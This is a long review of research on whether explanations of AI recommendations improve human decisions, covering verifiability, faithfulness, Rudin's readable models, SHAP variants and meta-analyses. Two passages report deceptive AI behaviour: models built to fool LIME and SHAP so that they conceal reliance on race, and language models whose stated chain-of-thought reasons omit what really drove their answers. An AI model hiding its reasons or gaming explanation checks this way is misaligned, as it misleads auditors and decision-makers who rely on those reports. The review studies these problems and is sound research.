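Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they worked with a model. Half judged from census profiles whether people earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again in a new order with the model's predictions. For eight cases, the screen also showed LIME's estimates of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar cases in the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on only ten of the 16.

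People overruled the model for three kinds of reasons. Some already had a firm view of the answer. One participant, for example, believed that truck drivers who haul private goods earn good money, and ignored a prediction to the contrary. Others objected to how the model treated the features. Their reasoning was often richer than a list of each feature's contribution. For example, they combined age, education and occupation into a "career stage". A third group distrusted the model itself, usually because it had been wrong about similar cases or seemed to rely on gender.

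The table pools both tasks and shows how many final answers were right.

| Before seeing the AI's advice | Right with feature contributions | Right with similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, model wrong | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Both wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| Both right | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| Person wrong, model right | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |
| All decisions | 130 of 208 | 148 of 208 |

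People were right 62.5% of the time when they saw feature contributions, the same as the model and barely better than the roughly 61% they managed alone. When they saw similar cases, they were right 71% of the time, which is better than either they or the model did alone (complementary performance).

Most of the harm appears in the top row, where people who had been right on their own gave a wrong final answer in 18 of 31 cases after seeing contributions. Several said they had only a weak view and deferred to the model. Others agreed with a few of the contributions and looked no further, and some accepted the prediction although they found the highlighted words meaningless. One participant complained that the highlighting made them "think less".

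Intuition also led people to overrule the model when it was right. When the explanation showed feature contributions, people changed six right answers to wrong ones although the model was also right, mostly because they objected to the exact weight of some feature. When it showed similar cases, people stayed wrong 16 of the 42 times the model could have corrected them, often because they trusted their own view of the answer.

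Similar cases worked best when they exposed the model's mistakes. In 23 decisions, the model had been wrong about both similar cases. It was also wrong about the new case in all 23, and people answered 20 of them correctly. This doesn't contradict the proof by Chen, Feng and colleagues, because the true answers came from the records, not from the model. Chen, Feng and colleagues had recommended adding such information, for instance how often the model is right when "Chicago" is an important word.

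The study is small, and Chen, Liao and colleagues call their numerical analysis exploratory. Their participants were also unlike most decision-makers, since 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning and only 4% had no experience of it. People with less experience of machine learning might not think to treat two past mistakes as a warning.

### When the answer can be checked

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, doubt that intuition about features will often be enough. They accept that people need to know the task, but argue that an explanation produces complementary performance only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer.

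Fok and Weld give the example of a maze, where the question is whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. Finding a path can take a long time, but if the AI draws one, a person can trace it in seconds. A person can also quickly check the answer to a factual question if the AI highlights the sentence that contains it in a trusted encyclopedia. A small change to the task can remove this advantage. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, one drawn path proves little, because the person would still have to find the routes to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help.

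If checking is perfect, even a poor model is useful. Suppose a model is right with probability *a*, a person working alone is right with probability *h*, and their mistakes are unrelated. The person accepts every right answer and solves the remaining cases herself, so together they are right with probability

$$a + (1 - a)h$$

In Fok and Weld's example, a model that is right 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%.

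Predicting reoffending is the opposite case. A judge can check that the defendant is 22 and has three earlier arrests, but she can't check whether he will commit another crime. Two defendants with identical files can turn out differently, so the same explanation would come with a right prediction for one and a wrong prediction for the other. Fok and Weld add that plausible reasons can make a model's error hard to see, while bad reasons can tempt people to reject a correct answer. A judge who correctly rejects the model's reasoning still has to decide the case from scratch.

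Their review of 29 combinations of study and task from published experiments fits this argument. In 21 of them, including all four on reoffending and the one on lending, they judged that the explanation did not permit verification, and there was no complementary performance, which means people and AI together doing better than either alone. In five, such as mazes and trivia questions, they found that the explanation permitted verification and that there was complementary performance. The other three also showed complementary performance, but people and AI may have achieved it without the explanation.

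The pattern is striking, but it includes only five successes, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations permitted verification after the outcomes had been published. The standard for success also matters, since an explanation can help people without making them outperform the AI. When Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalyzed an experiment on fake reviews, they found that all three types of explanation improved people's decisions, although nobody can verify from the text that a review is fake. In a second experiment, on whether a text was positive or negative, explanations added little to what people's own judgments already captured, and their decisions hardly improved.

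*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the American law school admission test, where a reader can check an argument against the question. People got 72.5% right when a language model's prediction came with a written explanation, and 48.5% with the prediction alone. The model alone got 60%. The explanations helped people accept right answers and recover from wrong ones, which is consistent with the verifiability argument. But Fok and Weld had listed an earlier experiment with written reasons for logical problems among those that did not permit verification. Either the newer explanations were easier to check, or the category is too loosely defined to classify such explanations in advance.

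Even with the explanations, people got fewer than half the questions right when the model was wrong. People may not check an argument even when they can. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people chains of reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Those who agreed with the model's answer were less likely to notice the errors, and missing steps were the hardest to spot. A loan officer who already wants to refuse an applicant may therefore be less likely to notice a gap in an argument for refusal.

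The asthma rule would fail Fok and Weld's test because it doesn't help a doctor verify anything about an individual patient, yet reading it may have saved lives. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions and agree that explanations can help people find faults in a model, so they would not see this as a counterexample. This suggests that doctors and judges may get some of an explanation's benefit before the first case, when someone who knows the field reads the model's general rules.

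### Matching the display to the task

Cognitive fit theory gives a different reason for the mixed results. Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, proposed in 1991 that people perform better when the form of the information suits the task. For example, a table is good for looking up last March's balance, and a graph is better for seeing whether balances are rising. With the wrong form, people have to convert the information in their heads, which takes effort and causes mistakes.

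*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) applies the theory to AI advice. The task and the display together shape the decision-maker's mental picture of the problem, which she uses to decide. A loan officer who thinks in terms of earlier customers might do better with similar cases than with a bar chart of each factor's contribution, even if both describe the same model.

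For a prediction of reoffending, the two theories differ on whether a better display could help. It could if fit matters, but it will achieve little if verification matters, because no display can reveal the future. The think-aloud study gives some support to fit. Participants couldn't verify incomes or professions from the screen, yet similar cases worked better than contributions, and participants found it hard to say whether a feature's exact weight was right. But the similar cases also came with true answers, so the benefit may have come from the extra evidence rather than the format. An experiment that showed the same information in two formats would be a fairer test.

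In Haag's analysis of 27 articles, the type of explanation alone made no significant difference to performance. This counts against any claim that one type is best. It is weaker evidence against cognitive fit theory, according to which the best type depends on the task, because advantages in some studies could cancel out disadvantages in others. But the theory could then explain almost any result, so to test it properly, researchers would have to specify which display fits a task before they see how people perform.

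### Correcting the model's intermediate steps

A concept bottleneck model lets a decision-maker correct a mistake she spots, whereas most explanations leave her able only to accept or reject the recommendation. The model first predicts concepts that people have names for, then uses only those concepts to make its recommendation. For example, a model for skin disease might estimate whether an image shows a "plaque" or "scale". A doctor who disagrees with an estimate can move a slider for that concept, and the model recalculates the diagnosis.

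The method's inventors had shown that the model became more accurate when a computer replaced wrong concepts with the correct ones. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave people the sliders so they could change the concepts themselves.

The expert study had 12 participants, all doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology. They judged whether each of ten images showed malignant melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on 70% of these images and the experts on 78%. Seven experts used the sliders, and they did about as well as the five who did not (78.6% against 78.0%). The experts never worked without the model, so we can't tell from this study whether the model helped them.

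Experts agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 66% of the images where they used the sliders, compared with 82% of the images where they didn't. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections reduced excessive trust. But the doctors may have used the sliders when they already had doubts.

Only 14 of the experts' 93 adjustments changed the model's diagnosis. The adjustments generally made the concepts at least as accurate as before, but the diagnoses mostly did not improve. This is probably because a doctor can correct the concepts the model detects in the image but not the rule that turns them into a diagnosis, so the model can't use her intuition about how the concepts relate to the disease. If the model gives "scale" far less weight than she does, correcting it will have little effect.

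The lay study had 104 participants, mostly university staff or students, who played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The model's concepts included the total of the player's cards, which anyone could check at a glance. One version of the model chose the best move 99% of the time in tests, and another did so 81% of the time. People who saw the concepts chose better moves than those who saw only the suggestion. With the more accurate model, people who saw the concepts were right 91% of the time, compared with 85% for those who didn't.

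Of the 52 players who had sliders, 23 used them. When they used them, they agreed with the model more often, but their moves were not significantly better. Most of the benefit to these players seems to have come from seeing the concepts. But those with the more accurate model would have done even better if they had followed every suggestion.

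## Must a useful explanation be true to the model?

A doctor can use sliders to correct a concept bottleneck model only because the model computes with the concepts shown on the screen. Most explanations don't guarantee this kind of match, and researchers disagree about how much a decision-maker should care. The child welfare screeners Zytek worked with mainly wanted information about the case at hand, in their own vocabulary of "risk factors" and "protective factors". She therefore suggests that accurate explanations may serve them better than explanations that are faithful to the model.

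She takes the terms "accuracy" and "fidelity" from Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec. The accuracy of an explanation is how well it generalizes to unseen cases. Its fidelity, or faithfulness, is how well it describes the model. The statement "a recent credit inquiry is a bad sign" is accurate if future applicants with recent inquiries default more often, and it is faithful as an explanation of Robert's score if the inquiry lowered that score.

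*Properties of Explanations*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that an explanation faithful to an accurate model will also be accurate. When the model is wrong, which is when the decision-maker most needs help, an explanation can be faithful without being accurate. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, notes that an explanation can be correct whether or not the prediction is, so a faithful explanation may correctly describe how the model reached a wrong prediction.

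Suppose an explanation is a short rule that gives the same yes-or-no answer as the model in 90 of 100 cases, and the model is right in 80. In the ten cases where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the rule gets between 70 and 90 cases right overall. At the top of that range, the unfaithful explanation is more accurate than the model. But a bank that had such a rule should use it instead of the model.

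Zytek's evidence is also weaker than her conclusion. The screeners asked for familiar words and fewer features, and a faithful explanation can have both. A designer can change "raised the score" to "risk factor", or add related contributions together, without misreporting anything. Zytek did not ask them to choose between a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one.

### A plausible reason that hides a mistake

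*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network for chest X-rays that used the word "portable" in the image. The word indicates the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the word can help predict disease without revealing anything about the lungs.

Imagine a similar model that gives the probability of pneumonia and flags any patient at 50% or above. One patient is in bed with a broken hip.

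| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Base value | 10 |
| "Portable" marker | +45 |
| Hazy patch in the lower left lung | +15 |
| Output | 70 |

Suppose the radiologist sees only the model's output and a written reason, "Hazy patch in the lower left lung, a common sign of pneumonia." Both claims are correct. She had thought the patch too faint to matter, but the model seems to have given it more weight, so she reports pneumonia.

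If she sees the table instead, she can catch the error. She knows this patient had a portable X-ray because of the hip. Without those 45 points, the output would be 25%, well below the threshold. She shouldn't treat 25% as a reliable estimate, since a model trained without the marker might weigh the patch differently, but she has good reason to go back to her own reading.

The written reason misleads her because it is accurate about patients in general. An absurd reason would have put her on her guard.

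### Rudin's case for models people can read

Rudin, a computer scientist, would solve this problem by using models that people can read for high-stakes decisions. She objects to explaining "black boxes", models that are either too complicated to understand or kept secret by their owners.

Her central argument is that explanations of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. A judge who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, and so can't trust the black box either.

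An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because both features are correlated with race in the data, a simple stand-in model could reproduce many of the predictions with the rule "predicted to be arrested because they are black". That rule would misdescribe the original model, which doesn't use race. Rudin believes ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its journalists fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores, then concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

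The argument is strongest against stand-in models like this one. A table of feature contributions isn't meant to reproduce the whole model, so it can be true but incomplete. Rudin replies that explanations often leave out what matters. In her example, the heat maps for why an image might show a Siberian husky and why it might show a flute look almost the same, so neither explains the network's answer.

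A readable model also makes it easier to add facts from outside the data. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. It also needs more than 130 items of information. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, independently of one another, the share of defendants with at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$$

Her alternative came from an algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules. The resulting list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. A judge could memorize the rules and would see at once that they don't use the current charge.

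Rudin says that readable models are often no less accurate than others on tables of meaningful features, such as credit files, though many people assume they are. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data. The home equity models described earlier fit her argument, since a readable one did better than a neural network. She concedes that deep learning has major advantages for images, where readability is harder to define, but she thinks designers can make these models somewhat readable without losing accuracy.

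Readable models also take more expertise and computing effort to build, and companies can't easily charge for a three-rule list. Rudin therefore considers a ban on deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker mandate would require developers of black boxes to report the accuracy of readable alternatives.

The X-ray example supports her concern about unfaithful reasons but not necessarily her remedy, because she accepts that even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed the "portable" problem.

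### Faithful to the model or to the data

Researchers who want faithful feature contributions still have to decide how to calculate them. SHAP uses the model's expected output when only some features are known, and the software can fill in the unknown features in two ways. It can ignore the known features, or it can use values that usually accompany them. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call the first approach true to the model and the second true to the data.

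In an invented example, a linear model subtracts 10 points for every standard deviation an applicant's card balances are above average. It ignores the number of cards, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the balances. For an applicant one standard deviation above average on both, the true-to-the-model method attributes −10 points to the balances and zero to the number of cards.

Under the true-to-the-data method, someone who knew only the number of cards would expect balances 0.8 standard deviations above average, and so an output 8 points lower. If the balances are already known, the number of cards changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives

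$$\phi_{\text{cards}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = -4, \qquad \phi_{\text{balances}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) = -6$$

A feature the model never uses gets 40% of the blame.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Using records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, they simulated applicants who took the features with the largest contributions and changed them to average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the true-to-the-model method ranked the features. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The true-to-the-data method found more of the 40, because it shared credit among genes that carried similar information. That is more useful to a biologist, who doesn't care which of these genes a particular model used.

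Chen, Janizek and colleagues consider the first method best for most explanations of AI systems. But the second can give credit to race even when the model excludes it, which they consider useful because it can reveal that other features are standing in for race. "Race contributed to this score" could therefore be false as a description of the computation but still be a useful warning about its effects. A judge would need to know which method produced the statement.

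The choice is still unsettled. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that researchers have cataloged at least four different "Shapley values" for explaining models, and it recommends that anyone who publishes such values name the version. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance from the data and the predictions alone, without access to the model. Such estimates can be true to the data, but they can't be checked against the model's workings.

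### Methods that disagree and models that deceive

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted toward the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

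The interviewees cared most about whether the top features matched. Krishna and colleagues measured this as the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. If one method's top three are inquiry, balances and income, and another's are inquiry, income and age, their agreement is 2/3. The team added measures for order and direction, compared six methods on four real datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. In a separate study with 24 data scientists, people in 86% of responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know what to do.

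Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, because their methods can answer different questions, as the card example shows. But a loan officer usually sees only one explanation and so cannot know that another method would have reversed the sign on bankruptcy.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train a model so that different explanation methods agree more about it. This could spare users some confusion, but it doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods can agree on the wrong features.

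Developers can also manipulate these explanations on purpose. LIME and many versions of SHAP test the model on altered cases, many of which don't resemble any real person. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can be built to detect these artificial cases and decide them by some harmless feature, while deciding real cases by race. The explanation then hides the use of race. Researchers have since proposed defenses, including *SHLIME* (2025), but a bank or court should not treat a vendor's own explanations as proof that a model is fair.

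### Do language models report their real reasons?

A language model can write its reasons before or along with its answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. Early tests raised doubts about whether these reasons reflect how the model reached its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues planted hints in questions, for instance by suggesting a wrong answer. The hints could change the model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasons. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasons themselves, for example by inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same after that, it probably didn't depend on the reasons.

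Newer models that write long chains of thought do better. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested three of them and found them substantially more faithful than ordinary models, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). But that test used multiple-choice exam questions and only one kind of hint, which appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions and justifying each with a different argument. It also found that newer models had improved but were "still not entirely faithful".

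Omission may be the harder problem for a decision-maker. *Lie to Me* describes research in which models appeared faithful but left out key factors. The radiologist's written reason had the same fault, because the hazy patch accounted for only a quarter of the total increase in the output. The paper also describes research suggesting that a model's internal draft may be more faithful than its visible answer, which is what a doctor would normally read.

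*Position* (2026) describes a test that a bank could adapt. If a language model recommends refusing Robert and gives his recent credit inquiry as the reason, the bank can remove the inquiry from the file and ask again. If the model still recommends refusal, the inquiry was not decisive. If the recommendation changes, the inquiry mattered, though other unstated factors may have too. *Position* also proposes using such tests to train models to give more faithful reasons.

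### What a readable model leaves unsolved

The child welfare model that Zytek studied was already a simple type. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that it was a LASSO regression, a weighted sum of features, trained on 461 features. One screener couldn't see why two parents' missing dates of birth should count as protective. Rudin could fairly answer that nobody can read 461 features, and that she recommends models small enough to hold in mind. Her position is harder to reconcile with the finding by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, cited by Krishna and colleagues, that supposedly readable models can make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes.

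A perfectly faithful explanation also doesn't remove the need to know the task, because the proof by Chen, Feng and colleagues applies to readable models too. A judge who reads the three CORELS rules learns exactly how the model treats a 19-year-old man, but not whether a particular 19-year-old man is an exception.

### A doctor and an auditor

Zytek's view implies showing a doctor the patient's findings that bear on the diagnosis, in clinical language. Rudin's implies giving her a short scoring system that she can add up herself, wherever one is accurate enough. A screen that separates facts about the patient from reasons for the score could partly satisfy both. "Hazy patch in the lower left lung" is a useful reminder under the heading "Findings in this image", but under "Why the model gave 70%" it leaves out three-quarters of the explanation.

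An auditor checking whether a model is fair has little use for an explanation that is accurate about the world but unfaithful to the model. Zytek acknowledges that if a developer combined race with other information in a feature called "socioeconomic factors", the friendlier label would hide the model's use of race. Rudin would give the auditor the model's rules. If the owner keeps them secret, the auditor can at least run the model on pairs of cases that differ only in race. Since age and criminal history can stand in for race, she would also have to compare the model's errors across racial groups.

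## Do explanations improve decisions on average?

The benefit of explanations should be measured against AI-only support, in which people see the same recommendation without an explanation. Suppose a bank's loan officers judge 70 of every 100 applications correctly on their own, 76 with a model's recommendation, and 77 with a recommendation and an explanation. The explanation adds one correct decision per 100, because the officers would get the other six from the recommendation alone. A vendor could still truthfully advertise that officers who see its explanations get seven more cases right than officers without the software.

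*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared three groups to separate the effect of AI predictions from the effect of explanations. Participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. One group worked without AI, another saw the AI's predictions, and a third saw the predictions along with rules that explained them. The predictions tended to improve decisions, but the explanations added no particular benefit. Haag notes that people followed the AI more often when it was right, and that the rules did not change this. The researchers suspected that participants had too much information to take in.

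Many experiments can't show whether explanations improve decisions on average. Haag excluded 82 reports from his 2026 meta-analysis because they had neither an unaided group nor an AI-only group.

### About one more right decision in a hundred

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Haag's meta-analysis covers 33 studies from 27 articles, all using tasks where each answer was either right or wrong. Haag left out experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support, because practice with one could affect their results with the next. Haag also left out experiments in which people only predicted what the model would say.

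The experiments used different tasks, so Haag converted each result into a standardized mean difference:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{average score with explanations} - \text{average score in the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 moderate. Across 4,589 participants, people who saw recommendations with explanations did 0.52 better than people with no support. Across 7,706 participants, they did 0.09 better than people who saw recommendations alone. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.09, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.01 to 0.16. Dropping any single study left the estimate between 0.08 and 0.10. The 0.52 and the 0.09 come from partly different experiments, so we can't simply subtract one from the other, but most of the benefit evidently comes from the recommendation.

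To turn 0.09 into cases, we need to know how much individual scores vary, and 10 percentage points is a reasonable assumption. If people who are right 75% of the time in the long run each judge 30 cases, luck alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{30}} \approx 7.9\%$$

If real differences in skill have a standard deviation of 6 points, the total standard deviation would be about 10. Under this assumption, explanations add 0.9 right decisions per hundred, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.6. Recommendations and explanations together add 5.2 per hundred compared with no support.

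One weakness of the measure is that it depends on how many cases each person judges. If each person judged 100 cases instead of 30, luck would matter less and the standard deviation would fall to about 7.4 points. One extra right decision per hundred would then count as 0.14 instead of 0.10, even though the explanation was no more helpful. Some experiments test people on 15 images and others on 500.

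A gain of 0.9 right decisions per hundred could still be worthwhile. A bank with 10,000 applications a year would make 90 more right decisions. If each one kept the bank from turning away a good payer, at a cost of $2,000, the bank would gain $180,000 a year. Reading the explanations might take the officers an extra minute per file, or about 167 hours a year, but that is a smaller concern than whether the gain is real.

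### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the danger that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. The usual problems were that researchers didn't report how they assigned participants to groups, or that they excluded participants after assigning them.

The table compares explanations with AI-only support. Its last column again assumes a standard deviation of 10 points.

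| | Standardized mean difference | 95% interval | Extra right decisions per hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 1.1 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 2.8 |
| Feature contributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 1.1 |
| Similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 0.7 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 | −0.2 |

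The high-risk studies found more than five times the gain of the low-risk ones, and the differences between the three risk groups were statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval, −0.01 to 0.15, includes zero. Haag also calls the result for studies with some concerns significant, though the interval printed for it includes zero. His standard for low risk was fairly lenient. He gave that rating to studies whose only fault was not publishing a plan in advance, because such plans are uncommon in much of this field.

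The benefit of AI support as a whole doesn't have this problem. People did 0.62 better with recommendations and explanations than with no support in the low-risk studies, and 0.37 better in those with some concerns. So the better experiments support the claim that AI advice helps people, but give little evidence that explaining the advice helps them further.

Feature contributions are the only kind of explanation in the table whose interval excludes zero, but this doesn't show that they work best. The differences between the three kinds were not significant, and the intervals for similar cases and counterfactuals are so wide that either could be moderately helpful or harmful. Haag also included "anchors" in the counterfactual group, although they are nearly the opposite of counterfactuals because they state which changes to a case would not alter the prediction.

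*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reached almost the same estimate with much less data, from nine articles. In 11 comparisons with 999 observations, adding explanations to AI support improved decisions by 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. AI support with explanations improved decisions by 0.59 compared with no support. Schemmer and colleagues reported no significant effect of explanations and Haag reported a significant one, but the two analyses differ mainly in how much data they had. They also share some experiments, so Haag's result does not independently confirm the earlier one.

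Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence figure as an explanation, while Haag counted predictions as AI-only support whether or not they came with a confidence figure. This difference matters because an explanation has less to add if the comparison group already has a confidence figure.

### Can people and AI beat the better of the two?

A bank that could legally automate its decisions would also want to know whether its officers and the AI together do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found no complementary performance on average. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose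 between fixed options, as in most decisions about loans or bail.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments tested different tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People judging fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are better at telling when to trust their own judgment.

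Explanations from the AI made no significant difference, and neither did confidence figures. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might give less attention to both and more to how people and AI divide the work. Their finding about explanations is consistent with Haag's, but it is weaker evidence because it comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, while Haag's comes from groups doing the same task.

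Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI and extract their results, 1,955 in total from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI's own performance, people with AI did 0.35 worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone, so more capable AI has not removed the problem.

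This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone. Those gains include the effect of the AI's answer, so they don't show that written reasons from language models work better than bar charts of feature contributions. The systems that gave explanations may also have given better answers, or researchers may have used them for easier tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone call this part of their analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. The data include measures of speed and creative quality as well as right and wrong decisions, and the human checks of the agents' work covered only 30 papers at each stage.

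### One session and no feedback

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that these averages are too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and recorded each experiment's setup. In a typical experiment, people attended a single session, had no practice, judged 30 cases (the median) and weren't told which of their answers were right.

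Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback, meaning that participants learned the correct answer, usually after every case. Only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed during the session. The other seven reported an average over the whole session, which mixes early mistakes with whatever people had learned by the end.

The lack of feedback could matter particularly for explanations. For example, a loan officer who learns whether each applicant repaid might notice after 50 cases that the model is usually wrong when its main reason is a recent credit inquiry. She could then use the explanation to decide which recommendations to doubt. Without feedback, she could rely only on her existing beliefs about credit inquiries.

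The results fit this account. When people had explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 worse with the AI than the person or the AI did alone, whichever was better. When they had both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better. The difference was about 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result, even though it is the most hopeful in the literature. The interval around the 0.30 runs from −0.18 to 0.48, and the estimate is based on only 24 results, which came from at most four papers according to Berger and colleagues' list. None of the 74 papers compared people who got feedback with otherwise similar people who didn't, so something else about those experiments may have produced the difference. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues checked 12 other characteristics,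 such as the type of task, but they still describe their findings as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Their measure also doesn't show what explanations add, because it compares a person and AI working together with the better of the two alone, not with a person who gets AI advice without explanations. One of the papers with both feedback and explanations is the study of incomes and reoffending described earlier, in which explanations had no benefit beyond the predictions alone. So feedback isn't enough to make every explanation useful.

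Even if feedback works, people who make high-stakes decisions rarely get it in time. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help when it is accurate and quick and when people can see the features that predict the outcome. Loan outcomes take too long, but a bank could have its officers practice on closed loan files and reveal the outcome after each one. These files would cover only applicants the bank accepted, so the officers would learn little about the people it usually turns away.

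Short experiments also miss habituation, which can bias some longer trials. In these trials, the same doctor gets advice for some randomly chosen patients and not for others. By her hundredth patient, the advice may have changed how she decides without it, so her unaided decisions no longer show how she would decide if she had never had the tool. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased estimates when people's use of the advice changes over time. They propose giving some decision-makers the tool throughout, never giving it to others, and starting or stopping access for the rest at different dates. This would sometimes require more decision-makers for the same precision, but it would separate the effect of the advice from the effect of getting used to it.

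### What the average hides

An average gain of 0.09 standard deviations could mean that explanations help slightly with every task, or that they help a lot with some and make decisions worse on others. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, that range runs from six fewer right decisions per hundred to seven more. A hospital choosing a display for one task can therefore learn very little from the average.

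The results in Haag's larger collection look less erratic. About half of the variation between its 68 comparisons was more than chance would produce, but this share fell to 15% when he removed the five most unusual ones. The average hardly changed, from 0.09 to 0.10. We would expect this pattern if explanations usually do very little, with a few exceptions. However, removing the most unusual results makes any collection look more consistent, and the exceptions may be the cases a designer wants to understand.

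In a reanalysis of two experiments with text, Guo and colleagues offer one reason for the exceptions. They estimated that people who made full use of the information in the texts could have been roughly 10% to 15% more accurate than people who had only the AI's prediction. That potential gain is far larger than explanations usually deliver, but the explanations helped mainly with fake reviews and gave people little new information about whether a review was positive or negative. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations to find out what information they miss, then choosing an explanation that supplies it. Most experiments start by choosing the explanation method.

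Who takes part could matter as much as the task, and many experiments recruit online workers. Most of them know little about criminal justice that they could combine with an explanation, so testing it on them may underestimate its value to a judge. It may also overestimate that value, since a judge may already know what the explanation contains. In meta-analyses, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant in 2024, but found in 2026 that online workers gained less from AI than other people did. Both results concern AI support in general, so they don't show whether experts gain more from explanations.

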